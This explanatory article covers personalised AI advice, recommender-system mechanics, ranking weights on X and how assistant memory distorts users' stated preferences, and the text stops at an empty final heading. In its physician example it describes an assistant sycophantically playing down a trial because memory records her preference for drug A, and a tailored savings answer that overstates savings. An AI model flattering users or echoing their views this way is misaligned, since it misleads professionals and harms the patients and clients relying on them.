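# Personalised AI recommendations: effects on users' autonomy and on professional decisions

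## What is personalised AI advice, and what are the worries about it?

Personalised AI advice is information or a recommendation that a software system adapts to one person, using information it holds or infers about them. Examples include a video site that orders its front page by what a viewer watched last week, and a chatbot that suggests a meatless dinner because its user mentioned months ago that she is vegetarian. Adapting output in this way is called personalisation. The system's internal representation of the person is its user model, which may be a list of numbers, a written profile or a set of stored notes.

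In customisation, by contrast, users set the options themselves, such as the topics on a news page. Sundar and Marathe (2010), in *Privacy top concern as users customize, personalize online experiences*, compared customisation with personalisation on a news site. Users confident with technology enjoyed the site more when they could change its settings. Less confident users preferred a site that chose stories based on their behaviour during one earlier visit, and they tended to rate those stories as better journalism than untailored ones. When the site promised not to use browsing data, the confident users became more willing to let it choose, while the less confident ones preferred to choose for themselves.

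Chat assistants combine customisation and personalisation. ChatGPT users can customise it by writing standing instructions that apply to every conversation, up to 1,500 characters on the free plan according to Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*. Notes that the system takes from old conversations on its own are personalisation. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016), in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, similarly distinguish "self-selected" from "pre-selected" personalisation, but add that people can knowingly choose the pre-selected kind. For example, one person may open Facebook because it curates news about friends, while another doesn't know that it does.

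Systems also differ in what they adapt. A recommender system is software that selects and ranks existing items, such as films, products or articles, by predicting how a user will respond to them. It can move an article up or down the list but cannot reword it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, writes new text. It is trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next, and it composes an answer by repeating that prediction. The answer depends on the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to write. The prompt contains the user's question and usually some instructions from the company that runs the assistant. If the assistant has a memory, meaning notes it keeps from earlier conversations for use in later ones, the prompt can include some of those notes too.

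A language model can adapt the recommendation, the reasons for it and the tone all at once. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) distinguishes two forms of tailoring that can leave the recommendation itself unchanged. Style-based personalisation adapts how the advice is expressed to the user's personality or taste, for example by using more exclamation marks for an extravert. Context-based personalisation adapts the framing and emphasis to the user's circumstances and values, so that a cautious saver and an ambitious one are given different arguments for the same investment.

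AI systems can tailor advice to a person's private tastes or professional work. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives an example of each: a birthday card with a jellyfish on it for a toddler who loves jellyfish, and lesson plans for a kindergarten teacher who likes 50-minute lessons. A poor birthday card does the family little harm, but much of the harm from poor professional advice falls on a pupil, client or patient who never saw the conversation. Some information about a professional is also more useful for tailoring than the rest. Their role and specialty help indicate what they need to know, whereas their habits show only what they have tended to do and may be out of date.

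### From the "Daily Me" to assistants with memory

Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, gave the idea its best-known early form in his book *Being Digital* (1995). In a passage reproduced in Elon University's *Chapter 12*, he imagined software that would read every newspaper and newswire and write a summary for a single reader. He called this newspaper, "printed in an edition of one", the Daily Me. In a second extract in the Elon University collection, he expected people to prefer a less personalised "Daily Us" on Sunday afternoons, with its surprises and its bargains in the ads, and imagined a knob for turning personalisation up or down.

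On the early web, users controlled personalisation themselves. My Yahoo, which opened in 1996, let people assemble a homepage from news, weather and sports modules. Control then moved towards the companies, according to *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours personalisation. ITIF describes the change as one from "the user tells the system" to "the system learns the user". Amazon began recommending products from purchase and browsing histories in 1998, and Google introduced personalised search in 2004.

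The activist Eli Pariser named the resulting worry in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). A filter bubble is a narrowed range of information produced by algorithmic selection for one person, or in Pariser's words "a unique universe of information for each of us". In his best-known example, an informal test, he asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution. One friend's first page of results featured the uprising, while another's left it out. This anecdote cannot show how common the problem is, and when Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues reviewed the research five years later, they found little empirical support for the worry.

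Assistants with memory extended personalisation from choosing items to writing advice. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched it that April. The first version mostly saved a fact when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also drawn on past conversations through a background process. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes this process and its 2026 successor, which revises old notes as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. Vonk found that by September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity all had memory, and that Claude's was on by default for every personal plan.

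In May 2026 OpenAI went further with *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*. Subscribers in the United States can connect their bank and investment accounts, and ChatGPT can save "financial memories" such as a debt to their parents or a plan to buy a car. OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about money. To show the difference personalisation makes, the company published two answers to the same request for a savings plan. Rahman and colleagues observe that both recommend cutting spending and automating savings. The tailored answer adds the user's $110,000 salary, their spending by category and monthly caps for several categories.

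The tailored answer is easier to act on, but it overstates how much the user would save. It lists about $1,620 of spending on dining between 1 February and 9 May, or roughly $500 a month. It then proposes a cap of $450 and predicts a saving of $150 to $250 a month, when its own figures give about $50. It makes the same mistake for shopping. One demonstration doesn't show how often such errors occur, but this one appears among the user's own numbers, where a reader may be least inclined to look for it.

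### What people gain

The most obvious benefit is less searching, since nobody can look through every film or product on a large site. A good ranking can also show users niche items and small creators they would not have known to look for. To show how much people rely on such rankings, ITIF cites company figures, including one from Netflix, which reported in 2016 that recommendations drove more than 80% of viewing. That figure measures use but doesn't show whether viewers liked what they watched more than what they would have found themselves.

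OpenAI's *Dreaming* illustrates relevance with a question about which parts an underwater photographer needs for automatic flash. Without memory, ChatGPT listed types of equipment and left the user to work out which were compatible. With memory, it named a specific trigger for the photographer's camera and housing, and warned that probably no single trigger would work fully with both of the photographer's flashes. OpenAI chose the example, but it fairly shows how knowing the facts of a case can improve an answer.

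For people with accessibility needs, the most important benefit may be that an assistant remembers those needs. ITIF lists them among the things an assistant can usefully remember, along with dietary preferences and recurring work tasks. Someone who uses a screen reader, for instance, would not have to ask in every new conversation for a description instead of a chart.

### A physician with a preference

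A hypothetical example illustrates the main worries. A physician treats a common condition for which guidelines accept two drugs, A and B. She has prescribed A for fifteen years, and her AI assistant has stored a note from their many conversations that she prefers it. She now asks the assistant what to prescribe for a new patient, an older man with weak kidneys. A recent trial found B safer for patients like him.

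The patient and the trial are invented, but the product is plausible. In 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free to verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists memory among the product's features.

If the assistant favours sources similar to those she has used before, she might never see the trial of B because papers about A will crowd it out. She would not be able to tell from the answer that the trial was missing. A colleague who asked the same question might see it in the first line, but they would have to compare answers to notice the difference.

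Or the answer might mention the trial but play it down, because the note in memory records that she likes A. A model is sycophantic when it excessively agrees with or mirrors its user. Sycophancy would be especially harmful here because she would take the answer for a second opinion when it largely repeated her own.

Someone else's interests could also influence the advice. Some AI search tools for physicians are funded by advertising instead of subscriptions, and EMARKETER's *OpenAI targets physicians with free ChatGPT, escalating AI race in healthcare* notes that drug advertisements raise concerns about bias and trust. A company with a stake in either drug could use what the assistant knows about her, for example that she distrusts new treatments and worries about cost, to choose the arguments she would find hardest to resist. A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses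 a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it. Choosing arguments to suit the listener is not necessarily manipulation, since a good colleague does it too.

Finally, after months of answers that fit her practice, she might see less reason to check the sources and end up following an answer that is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement was, or could have been, better. Automation bias is the general tendency to accept automated recommendations without adequate checking.

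Her preference may shift as she uses the system. Each answer that opens with A makes her a little more likely to prescribe A again, and the system can then count that prescription as further evidence that she prefers A. The same loop can arise in recommender systems that learn from engagement, meaning measurable responses such as clicks, watch time and replies. Companies often use engagement as a proxy for what a user values.

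This matters for her autonomy, her capacity to form and act on judgements and values that she would endorse on reflection. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues set out the argument that personalised media might steer people who do not know they are being influenced, and the opposing argument that people who can choose their own content have more say than readers who take whatever an editor prints. The physician's AI assistant could likewise weaken or support her autonomy. It could give a better answer than a system with no memory by using the same note to tell her that she usually starts with A, that a recent trial favours B for patients with weak kidneys, and that her usual choice conflicts with the trial's finding here.

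Without the trial, the choice between A and B would be a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that several options are defensible and the choice depends on how the chooser weighs benefits and risks. Tailoring can affect the advice most in such cases because no fact settles the matter. In medicine, though, the preferences that should count are largely the patient's, and the note in memory records the physician's preferences.

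### How researchers measure the effects

An imagined case can show how advice might go wrong, but not how often it does. Randomised experiments, in which researchers assign people to different conditions by chance, are the most useful tool for measuring that. With enough people, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the condition, so the condition probably caused any difference in results. In an observational study, researchers compare groups they did not assign, such as people who switched an AI's memory on and people who left it off, and these groups may have differed from the start.

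Rahman and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 240 people. Each participant ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI adviser and ranked them again. The adviser argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance. For half of the participants, the adviser's prompt included their age, occupation, income and values, and an instruction to tie every reply to a fact about their life. The other half received untailored advice, although their adviser also saw their first ranking and their reasons for it. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan beforehand so that they could not change it unnoticed to suit the results.

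An effect size measures how large a difference is. After the conversation, 59.2% of participants with context-based personalisation changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those without it. The simplest effect size is the difference between these percentages, about 24 percentage points. For outcomes on a scale, such as a trust rating, researchers often divide the difference between the group averages by the typical spread of individual scores. By a common rule of thumb, a result of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

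The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of changing one's ranking were 35.0 to 65.0, or 0.54, without the tailoring and 59.2 to 40.8, or 1.45, with it. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 2.7, where 1 would mean no difference. People were about 1.7 times as likely to change their ranking with the tailoring (59.2% versus 35.0%), not 2.7 times as likely, because odds ratios make changes in the probability of common events look larger than they are.

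Rahman and colleagues themselves report an odds ratio of 2.04 for a different outcome, greater movement towards the AI's ranking. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.23 to 3.38. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation because the whole range is above 1, but the true effect could be modest or large.

This experiment gave both groups AI advice and varied its personalisation. Many studies of professionals instead compare people who have AI advice with people who don't. Such a comparison can show whether AI advice changes a doctor's decision, but not what tailoring the advice to that doctor would add.

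## How does a recommender system predict what a person wants?

A recommender system uses a log of what a person did, such as the posts they liked and the videos they abandoned, to predict how they would respond to items they have not seen. It relies on past behaviour because it cannot observe what the person wants. The company that runs the system decides how much each kind of response should count, and the software sorts the items by the weighted total of the predicted responses.

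X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed public example. It first published part of the code behind its "For You" feed in 2023. A much larger release in August 2026 included the weights for different signals, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. However, outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes, as Bekavac and Mayer (2026) note in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. In the 2025 release, they found 13 points where the code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out.

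### From a log to a ranked list

X logs likes, replies, reposts, shares and dwell time, which is how long a person looks at a post before scrolling on. When someone opens the feed, the system builds a user model from their recent actions and the accounts they follow. Grundy, a book recommender that Elaine Rich created in 1979, asked readers questions and assigned them to "stereotypes". Modern systems usually represent a person as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that the software adjusts as it records more of their behaviour.

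A large site has too many items to examine each one closely, so the next step, retrieval, quickly narrows them down. *FORGE* (2025), a paper on industrial recommenders, describes cutting billions of items to tens of thousands. X gathers recent posts from accounts the person follows and searches the rest of the site for others. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code describes one neural network that turns the person's history into a vector and another that turns each post into a vector. The system then keeps the posts with the largest dot products, calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Bekavac and Mayer found that retrieval produced about 1,700 candidates in the 2025 version. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the person has already seen.

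A slower, more accurate model then estimates how likely the person is to like each candidate post, reply to it, mute its author, report it or respond in other ways. X's model is a transformer, the type of neural network also used in language models. A formula combines the estimates into one score per post, and the system sorts the posts by score.

X's model scores each post without regard to the other candidates. This lets the system store and reuse scores, but eight posts by one prolific author could all land near the top of the sorted list. X therefore lowers the score of each further post by the same author. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the August 2026 code with the help of AI, the first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps 43.75%, and no post keeps less than 25%. By the same account, 50 posts survive the ranking and 35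 reach the feed. The spares replace any posts that a final safety check removes.

The system logs the person's responses and uses the updated log for the next request. But the log holds no responses to the many candidates the system didn't recommend. If the system wrongly predicted that the person would dislike one of them, nothing in the log will correct the mistake.

### Learning from items and from other people

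Content-based filtering recommends items that resemble those a person already liked. The music service Pandora describes each song by up to 450 attributes and plays songs with similar attributes. It can start from a single song, but it rarely plays anything very different from that song.

Collaborative filtering uses the behaviour of other people. Last.fm, another music service, compared what each listener played with what others played, and suggested songs that people with similar habits often chose. This method needs no description of the music. If people who love a certain cello suite also tend to love a certain film score, the system can recommend the score to other fans of the suite without information about why the two go together. However, it needs data on a lot of behaviour. Most current systems combine both methods.

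The best-known form of collaborative filtering is matrix factorisation. For films, it starts with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each film and the ratings users have given. Nearly all the cells are empty. Matrix factorisation fills them by giving each user and each film a short vector, chosen so that the vectors reproduce the known ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, report that in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, it outperformed older methods based on similar users or items. They add that a number in a vector may correspond to a recognisable trait, such as how quirky a film is, or to something nobody can interpret.

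Write pᵤ for the vector of user u and qᵢ for the vector of film i. The predicted rating is their dot product:

r̂ᵤᵢ = pᵤ · qᵢ

Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, and the first happens to track drama and the second humour. A viewer with the vector (2, 1) would get these predictions for three films:

| Film | Vector | Calculation | Predicted stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal drama | (1.5, 1) | 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 | 4.0 |
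| Satire | (0.5, 2) | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 | 3.0 |
| Action film | (1, −0.5) | 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) | 1.5 |

The system would recommend the legal drama. To find good vectors in the first place, it starts with random ones and adjusts them to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = Σ [ (rᵤᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)² + λ(‖pᵤ‖² + ‖qᵢ‖²) ]

The sum runs over every rating that people gave. The first term is the squared difference between the real rating, rᵤᵢ, and the prediction. The second is the regularisation term, which penalises large numbers because ‖pᵤ‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in the user's vector. Without this penalty, the model could match a handful of ratings perfectly with extreme vectors that predict other ratings badly. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

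Now suppose the viewer gives the satire five stars. The prediction was three, so the squared error is 4. With λ at 0.1, the penalty adds 0.1 × (5 + 4.25), or 0.925, and this rating contributes 4.925 to the loss. To reduce it, a common method moves the user's vector a small step in this direction:

error × film's vector − λ × user's vector

With a step size of 0.1, the viewer's vector changes from (2, 1) to (2.08, 1.39). The prediction for the satire rises from 3.0 to about 3.8. The legal drama, which also has some humour, rises from 4.0 to about 4.5, and the action film falls from 1.5 to about 1.4. One rating has changed the predictions for two films the viewer has not rated. In full training the films' vectors change as well, so the viewer's five-star rating also slightly changes what the system recommends to other people.

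### From predictions to a score

Social media and video sites rarely ask for star ratings, and they track many kinds of response at once. The usual ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted response)

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) separates this formula's predictions of a user's responses from its weights, which the platform sets according to how much it judges each response to be worth.

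A recommender's ranking depends heavily on the weights it gives to different predictions. For example, a hypothetical video site has to rank a celebrity clip and a tutorial on fixing a tap. For each video, it predicts the chance of a click, the average minutes watched by everyone who sees the title (including those who don't click), and the chance that the viewer would call the video worth their time.

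| | Celebrity clip | Tap tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Expected minutes watched | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of stated satisfaction | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score with weights 10, 1 and 1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Score with weights 5, 2 and 5 | 3.7 | 6.9 |

The clip ranks above the tutorial with the first set of weights and below it with the second, although the predictions are the same. In this example, the clip ranks higher whenever the weight on clicks is more than three times the other two weights combined.

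X scores a post for each viewer by multiplying the predicted probability of each response by a weight. In 2023 the weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and in August 2026 X cut the reply weight to 5, according to Li and Gao. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the weight for a report at -234, which led to a popular but mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people have done. Rare responses need large weights to have any effect on the order of posts, and a 0.1% chance that the viewer will report a post lowers its score by 0.234 points, about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it.

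The weights also change often. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread, that the penalty for "not interested" had grown from 43.2 points in August to 55.72. This thread also relies on an AI-assisted reading of the code.

Adjusting the weights can't fix every problem with the score, because in any sum a high value for one prediction can make up for a low value for another. A post can rank highly on predicted likes and reposts alone, even if few people are likely to reply. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did not narrow the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sources. They then tried a rule that lowers a post's whole score unless the system predicts enough replies and quotes. At a strict setting, the low-credibility posts' share of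 exposure fell by about 8%.

This was a simulation, so real users might respond differently. The rule also failed to demote posts that made misleading individual claims, because those posts did not depend especially on likes and reposts. Predicted engagement is a poor guide to whether a claim is true.

### What people click and what they value

Companies rely on engagement largely because it is easy to record. They can log every click, while most people never answer a survey about whether a video was worth their time. But people also engage with things they dislike, so engagement can be a misleading measure of what they want.

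Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the university's AI institute, describes a study of 715 X users that measured this gap. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their colleagues surveyed the users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They then scored the posts in each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds against the same values. The "Following" feed draws on accounts the person chose. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with, which the system treats as interest. The study compared people's existing feeds and did not test whether a different ranking would make them better off.

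Choosing a better signal is hard, as the example of replies shows. Li and Gao count a reply as a thoughtful response because it takes effort to write. Bernstein points out that people engage with posts sometimes because they agree and sometimes because they are angry. An angry reply also takes effort, and a system that did not analyse the text would record it as the same event as a reply that agrees.

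Dwell time raises a similar problem. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reviewed the original release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023). He welcomed the apparent absence of dwell time from the formula, because people cannot help staring at some posts they would never choose to share. By August 2026, however, each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 points, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, so about two minutes counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. Narayanan also welcomed the heavy penalty for negative feedback, because it lets people improve their feed by marking what they don't want.

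The Stanford team built a browser extension that reorders the feed according to the values users state. Epstein warns that this could produce feeds that merely echo a person's tastes. Two separate questions are whether ranking narrows the range of political views people see and whether a system can raise its score by changing what its users like.

### New items and popular items

Collaborative filtering has little data on new users or items, a difficulty called the cold start problem. For a new item, the system can use the item's content instead, such as the words in an article. For a new user, it can ask about their interests or start with what is popular. X's code includes an option, off by default, that removes almost all strangers' posts from a new user's feed until the system has more data on that user.

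Even after the first few responses, a system's estimate can be wrong by chance. Suppose a popular article has had 500 clicks from 10,000 showings, a rate of 5%. A new article has had 20 showings and no clicks. If the new article's true click rate were 10%, twice the popular article's rate, there would still be a 12% chance of that result (0.9 to the power of 20). A system that always showed the article with the higher observed rate would drop the new one and never collect the data needed to correct its estimate. The popular article would collect more showings and more clicks. This contributes to popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more often than users' interests justify.

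Recommender systems usually fill gaps in their data through exploration, which means showing some items partly to learn how people respond to them. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X can lift one post to around 15th or 16th place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. X's code also contains a more systematic method, a multi-armed bandit, which is off by default. For each new post, the bandit draws a like rate at random from the range that fits the data so far, then it picks the post with the highest draw. A post with little data has a wide range, so it sometimes gets picked. As people respond to the post, its range narrows and chance has less effect on the choice.

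When a recommender system explores, it shows some people a worse item so that it can serve others better later. This does little harm if the item is a post halfway down a feed, but it could do much more if the item is advice on a medical treatment.

### Recommenders that generate the next item

Basic matrix factorisation ignores the order of events. Someone who moved from beginners' guitar lessons to advanced ones gets the same vector as someone who watched and rated the same lessons in reverse order. Sequence-based recommenders treat a person's history as an ordered series and predict what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. X's current ranking model is built on this idea. The company says it has removed every hand-designed feature and that the model estimates relevance from a person's sequence of likes, replies and shares.

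Generative recommenders write out the identifier of the next item directly, where older systems compare the user with items in an index. They use semantic IDs, short sequences of codes based on an item's content. The codes usually run from coarse to fine, so similar items tend to share their first codes, as neighbouring houses share the start of a postcode. *HASTE* (2026) uses four codes per item and gives the probability of generating an item as a product:

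P(item | history) = P(c₁ | history) × P(c₂ | history, c₁) × P(c₃ | history, c₁, c₂) × P(c₄ | history, c₁, c₂, c₃)

If the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the item has a 3% chance.

Semantic IDs help with cold start because a new song can get its codes from its content before anyone has played it. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, reports that using them as inputs to more conventional ranking models improved how Google, Kuaishou and Meta handled new items.

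Generative models could also simplify the pipeline. *UniSGR* (2026) argues that the usual pipeline trains each stage for its own narrow task and not for the final recommendation. In one of two experiments on live users at Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, Tikhonovich (2026, *Gryphon*) replaced more than 15 candidate generators and a preliminary ranking stage with one generative model. The main gain was a simpler system; total listening time rose by 0.25% over seven days, which was not statistically significant.

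Two months later, *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) replaced the final ranking stage as well, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%. The model encodes a listener's history once and generates semantic IDs. Several songs can share an ID, so a second component scores the individual songs. During training, that component learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model, which takes in up to 8,000 past events and would need too much computing power to run for every listener.

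Both experiments compared one personalised system with another, so they don't show what personalisation adds. A rise in active users also doesn't show whether people preferred the music. The newer design, Gryphon-v2, keeps the older value judgement because it still orders songs by a sum of predicted scores with fixed weights. Other companies may keep more of the old pipeline. *TGR* (2026) describes installing generative models one stage at a time, behind the existing safety and business-rule filters.

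### The same machinery in professional feeds

The physician who prefers drug A might subscribe to a literature alert, a service that selects new papers for her. It can log responses such as opening an abstract or saving an article. Cold start is a constant problem because the alert is meant to find papers that hardly anyone has read. The text of a paper and her specialty therefore matter more for its predictions than such information would for films.

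If a doctor has mostly opened papers about drug A, an alert that ranks papers by predicted clicks would put a trial favouring drug B low on the list, however much it matters for her next prescription. The developers could move the trial up by also scoring papers on the quality of the study and its relevance to her patients. Someone would have to define quality and relevance, since neither can be defined from clicks.

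A recruiting site recommends people, who have preferences of their own. The site might therefore multiply the chance that a recruiter contacts a candidate by the chance that the candidate replies. A candidate with a 60% chance of being contacted and a 10% chance of replying would score 0.06. Another with chances of 30% and 40% would score 0.12 and rank higher, even though the recruiter is half as likely to contact them.

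A recruiter's log also reflects their habits. If they have rarely opened the profiles of people with a career break, the system will predict that they won't open the next one and will place it further down, where they are less likely to see it. The missing click then appears to confirm the prediction. The success of a hire would be a better measure than a click, but it is known only months later and only for the people the recruiter chose.

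## How does a language model adapt its advice to one person?

Personal information can affect a language model's answer through the prompt or through the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine its predictions. Most assistants use the prompt, adding custom instructions, profiles, memories and data from connected accounts as text while the model stays the same for everyone. This makes personalisation easy to add and fairly easy to undo, since a line deleted from the prompt has no effect on the next answer. Changing the weights requires further training.

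### Instructions and profiles

Custom instructions are standing requests that users write themselves, such as "answer briefly" or "I teach eight-year-olds". *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) turned each user's strongest tastes in style into at most four instructions, such as a preference for tables. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 100 prompts once without instructions and once with each user's instructions. The tailored answers won 68% of comparisons with untailored ones, but the winners were chosen using estimates of the users' tastes, not by the users themselves. By the same estimates, one person's instructions did not benefit other people on average, which suggests that the gain came from a better fit and not from better writing.

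A user's standing instructions apply to every question, whether or not they suit it. A teacher who asks for short answers with lesson plans in mind will also get a short answer about a drug interaction. The instructions also contain only what the user thought to write down.

A profile is a description of the user that software compiles from other data. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested profiles with 992 people who sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Everyone first filled in a long survey. For one group, a language model turned the answers into a summary for the chatbot's prompt. It rewrote a score for "need for cognition" as "likes mental challenges", and a 4 out of 5 as "often stays on task". The second group's chatbot received summaries of each person's earlier sessions, and the third group's received nothing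 personal. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on either kind of tailoring.

A profile lets an assistant tailor its first answer. But an entry such as "often stays on task" reads like an established trait, when it is the user's self-rating on one day. A profile with only age, gender and job is even riskier, because the model has to infer the rest from what is typical of the group, much as the Grundy system did with its stereotypes in 1979.

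### Connected accounts

Some assistants also draw on a user's email, calendar, files or bank account. These sources supply recent, detailed facts that few users would type out, such as the spending by category in OpenAI's savings example. Assistants can also combine information that the user kept separate. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) notes that a health question to Gemini may interact with the user's calendar or email.

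Account data records events but not the reasons for them. A payment to a pharmacy doesn't show who the medicine was for, and a free hour in a calendar doesn't mean its owner wants a meeting. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that memory systems can record a tool's observation, or the assistant's own suggestion, as the user's decision.

### From a remark to a flat rule

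According to *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), memory systems summarise a conversation, store the summary and later retrieve whatever seems relevant to a new question. A physician's remark about preferring drug A, for example, can change during this process.

Suppose a physician once typed, "I usually start with A, but only when the patient's kidneys are healthy." After the conversation, a language model extracts what is worth keeping. For example, the extraction prompt in *MemBubble* (2026), a test of how memory affects the variety of answers, instructs the model to keep stable facts, preferences and well-grounded traits, and to leave out passing moods, one-off tasks and anything it cannot support with a verbatim quote from the user. In the physician's case, the system stores "User is a physician who prefers drug A for this condition." This note would pass the quotation test because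 she did say that she usually starts with A, but it omits her requirement that the patient's kidneys be healthy.

Months later she asks what to prescribe for the older man with weak kidneys. The system turns her question and every stored note into vectors, and usually ranks the notes by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · m) / (‖q‖ × ‖m‖)

Here q is the question's vector, m is the note's, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a simplified example with two numbers, one for the condition being treated and one for kidneys, the question might be (4, 3) and the stored note (1, 0). Their similarity is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, which could easily be the highest score among her notes. A note that still mentioned healthy kidneys might be (1, 1) and score 0.99. Similarity measures whether two texts share a topic, so that note would rank highly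 even though this patient's kidneys are not healthy. The language model could detect the mismatch when it writes the answer, but only if the note still mentions healthy kidneys.

Finally, the system assembles the prompt. Sample prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contain general instructions, guidance on using memories and the 20 memories most similar to the question. The moderate guidance is to use a memory where it is clearly relevant, while the "aggressive" guidance is to leave one out only if it is completely unrelated and would mislead. The aggressive wording would give the model an explicit reason to bring up drug A.

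The model might still find the trial and correctly recommend B. But the prompt now contains the physician's preference for A without the exception, which would have ruled out A for this patient and supported B.

Garg and colleagues tested whether four memory systems lost important details about invented characters. One character, Thorne, builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. One system stored that he builds automatons and keeps a motivation chart, but dropped the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10, the model answered "probably not a full new build" but said he might tinker. The correct answer was no. All four systems lost important details when the researchers spread a condition over several sentences.

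Neither retrieving more memories nor using a stronger model to write them helped much. Storing whole conversations word for word preserved the conditions but made scattered facts harder to find. The researchers designed the questions to provoke failures, so their results don't show how often conditions get lost in ordinary use.

An assistant's notes about a person can also go out of date. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) reports a small test of two memory products. Both updated a person's role when the correction came up in the same conversation. When the role changed and the assistant wasn't told, both kept the old role as a plain fact, with nothing to mark it as out of date. If the physician read the trial of B and changed her practice, but discussed it only with colleagues, her assistant's notes would still list her as preferring A.

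### What ChatGPT has stored about its users

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 users, who had requested their records under European privacy law and donated them. They found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without being asked. They counted a memory as requested if the user's message contained a word such as "remember" or "save", so they may have missed some requests that were worded differently, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

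Twenty-eight percent of the memories contained personal data as the law defines it, such as names. About 7% contained data in specially protected categories, most often health, and 35% of the participants had health information stored in memory. The researchers also found psychological insights in 52% of memories. Nearly three-quarters of these recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, so many were less intrusive than the term "psychological insights" suggests. Others were more revealing, such as a note that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

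The study's most reassuring figure, 84%, measures how well memories were grounded in what users had said by counting shared words. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's full history, compared with 47% when the researchers looked only at the message that triggered the memory. The full history included memories that ChatGPT had written earlier, so an old mistake could count as support for a new one. Shared words are also weak evidence that a memory kept the user's conditions, because nearly every word of "prefers drug A" could come from a sentence that goes on to list the exceptions.

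Dash and colleagues also asked a language model to judge whether each memory ChatGPT had stored followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that the judging model did not have.

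Zaman and Hoque found a similar result in a larger and quite different group of 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT had created 95% of the group's 7,051 stored memories without being asked. They also describe ChatGPT storing passing symptoms as lasting conditions, such as a "persistent dry cough".

Both studies cover the older list of saved memories. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 OpenAI had replaced that list with a general summary as the default. Users can read and correct the summary. They can also see which stored information ChatGPT used for an answer, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Nobody has yet published a comparable count for the new system's notes.

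### Training on preferences

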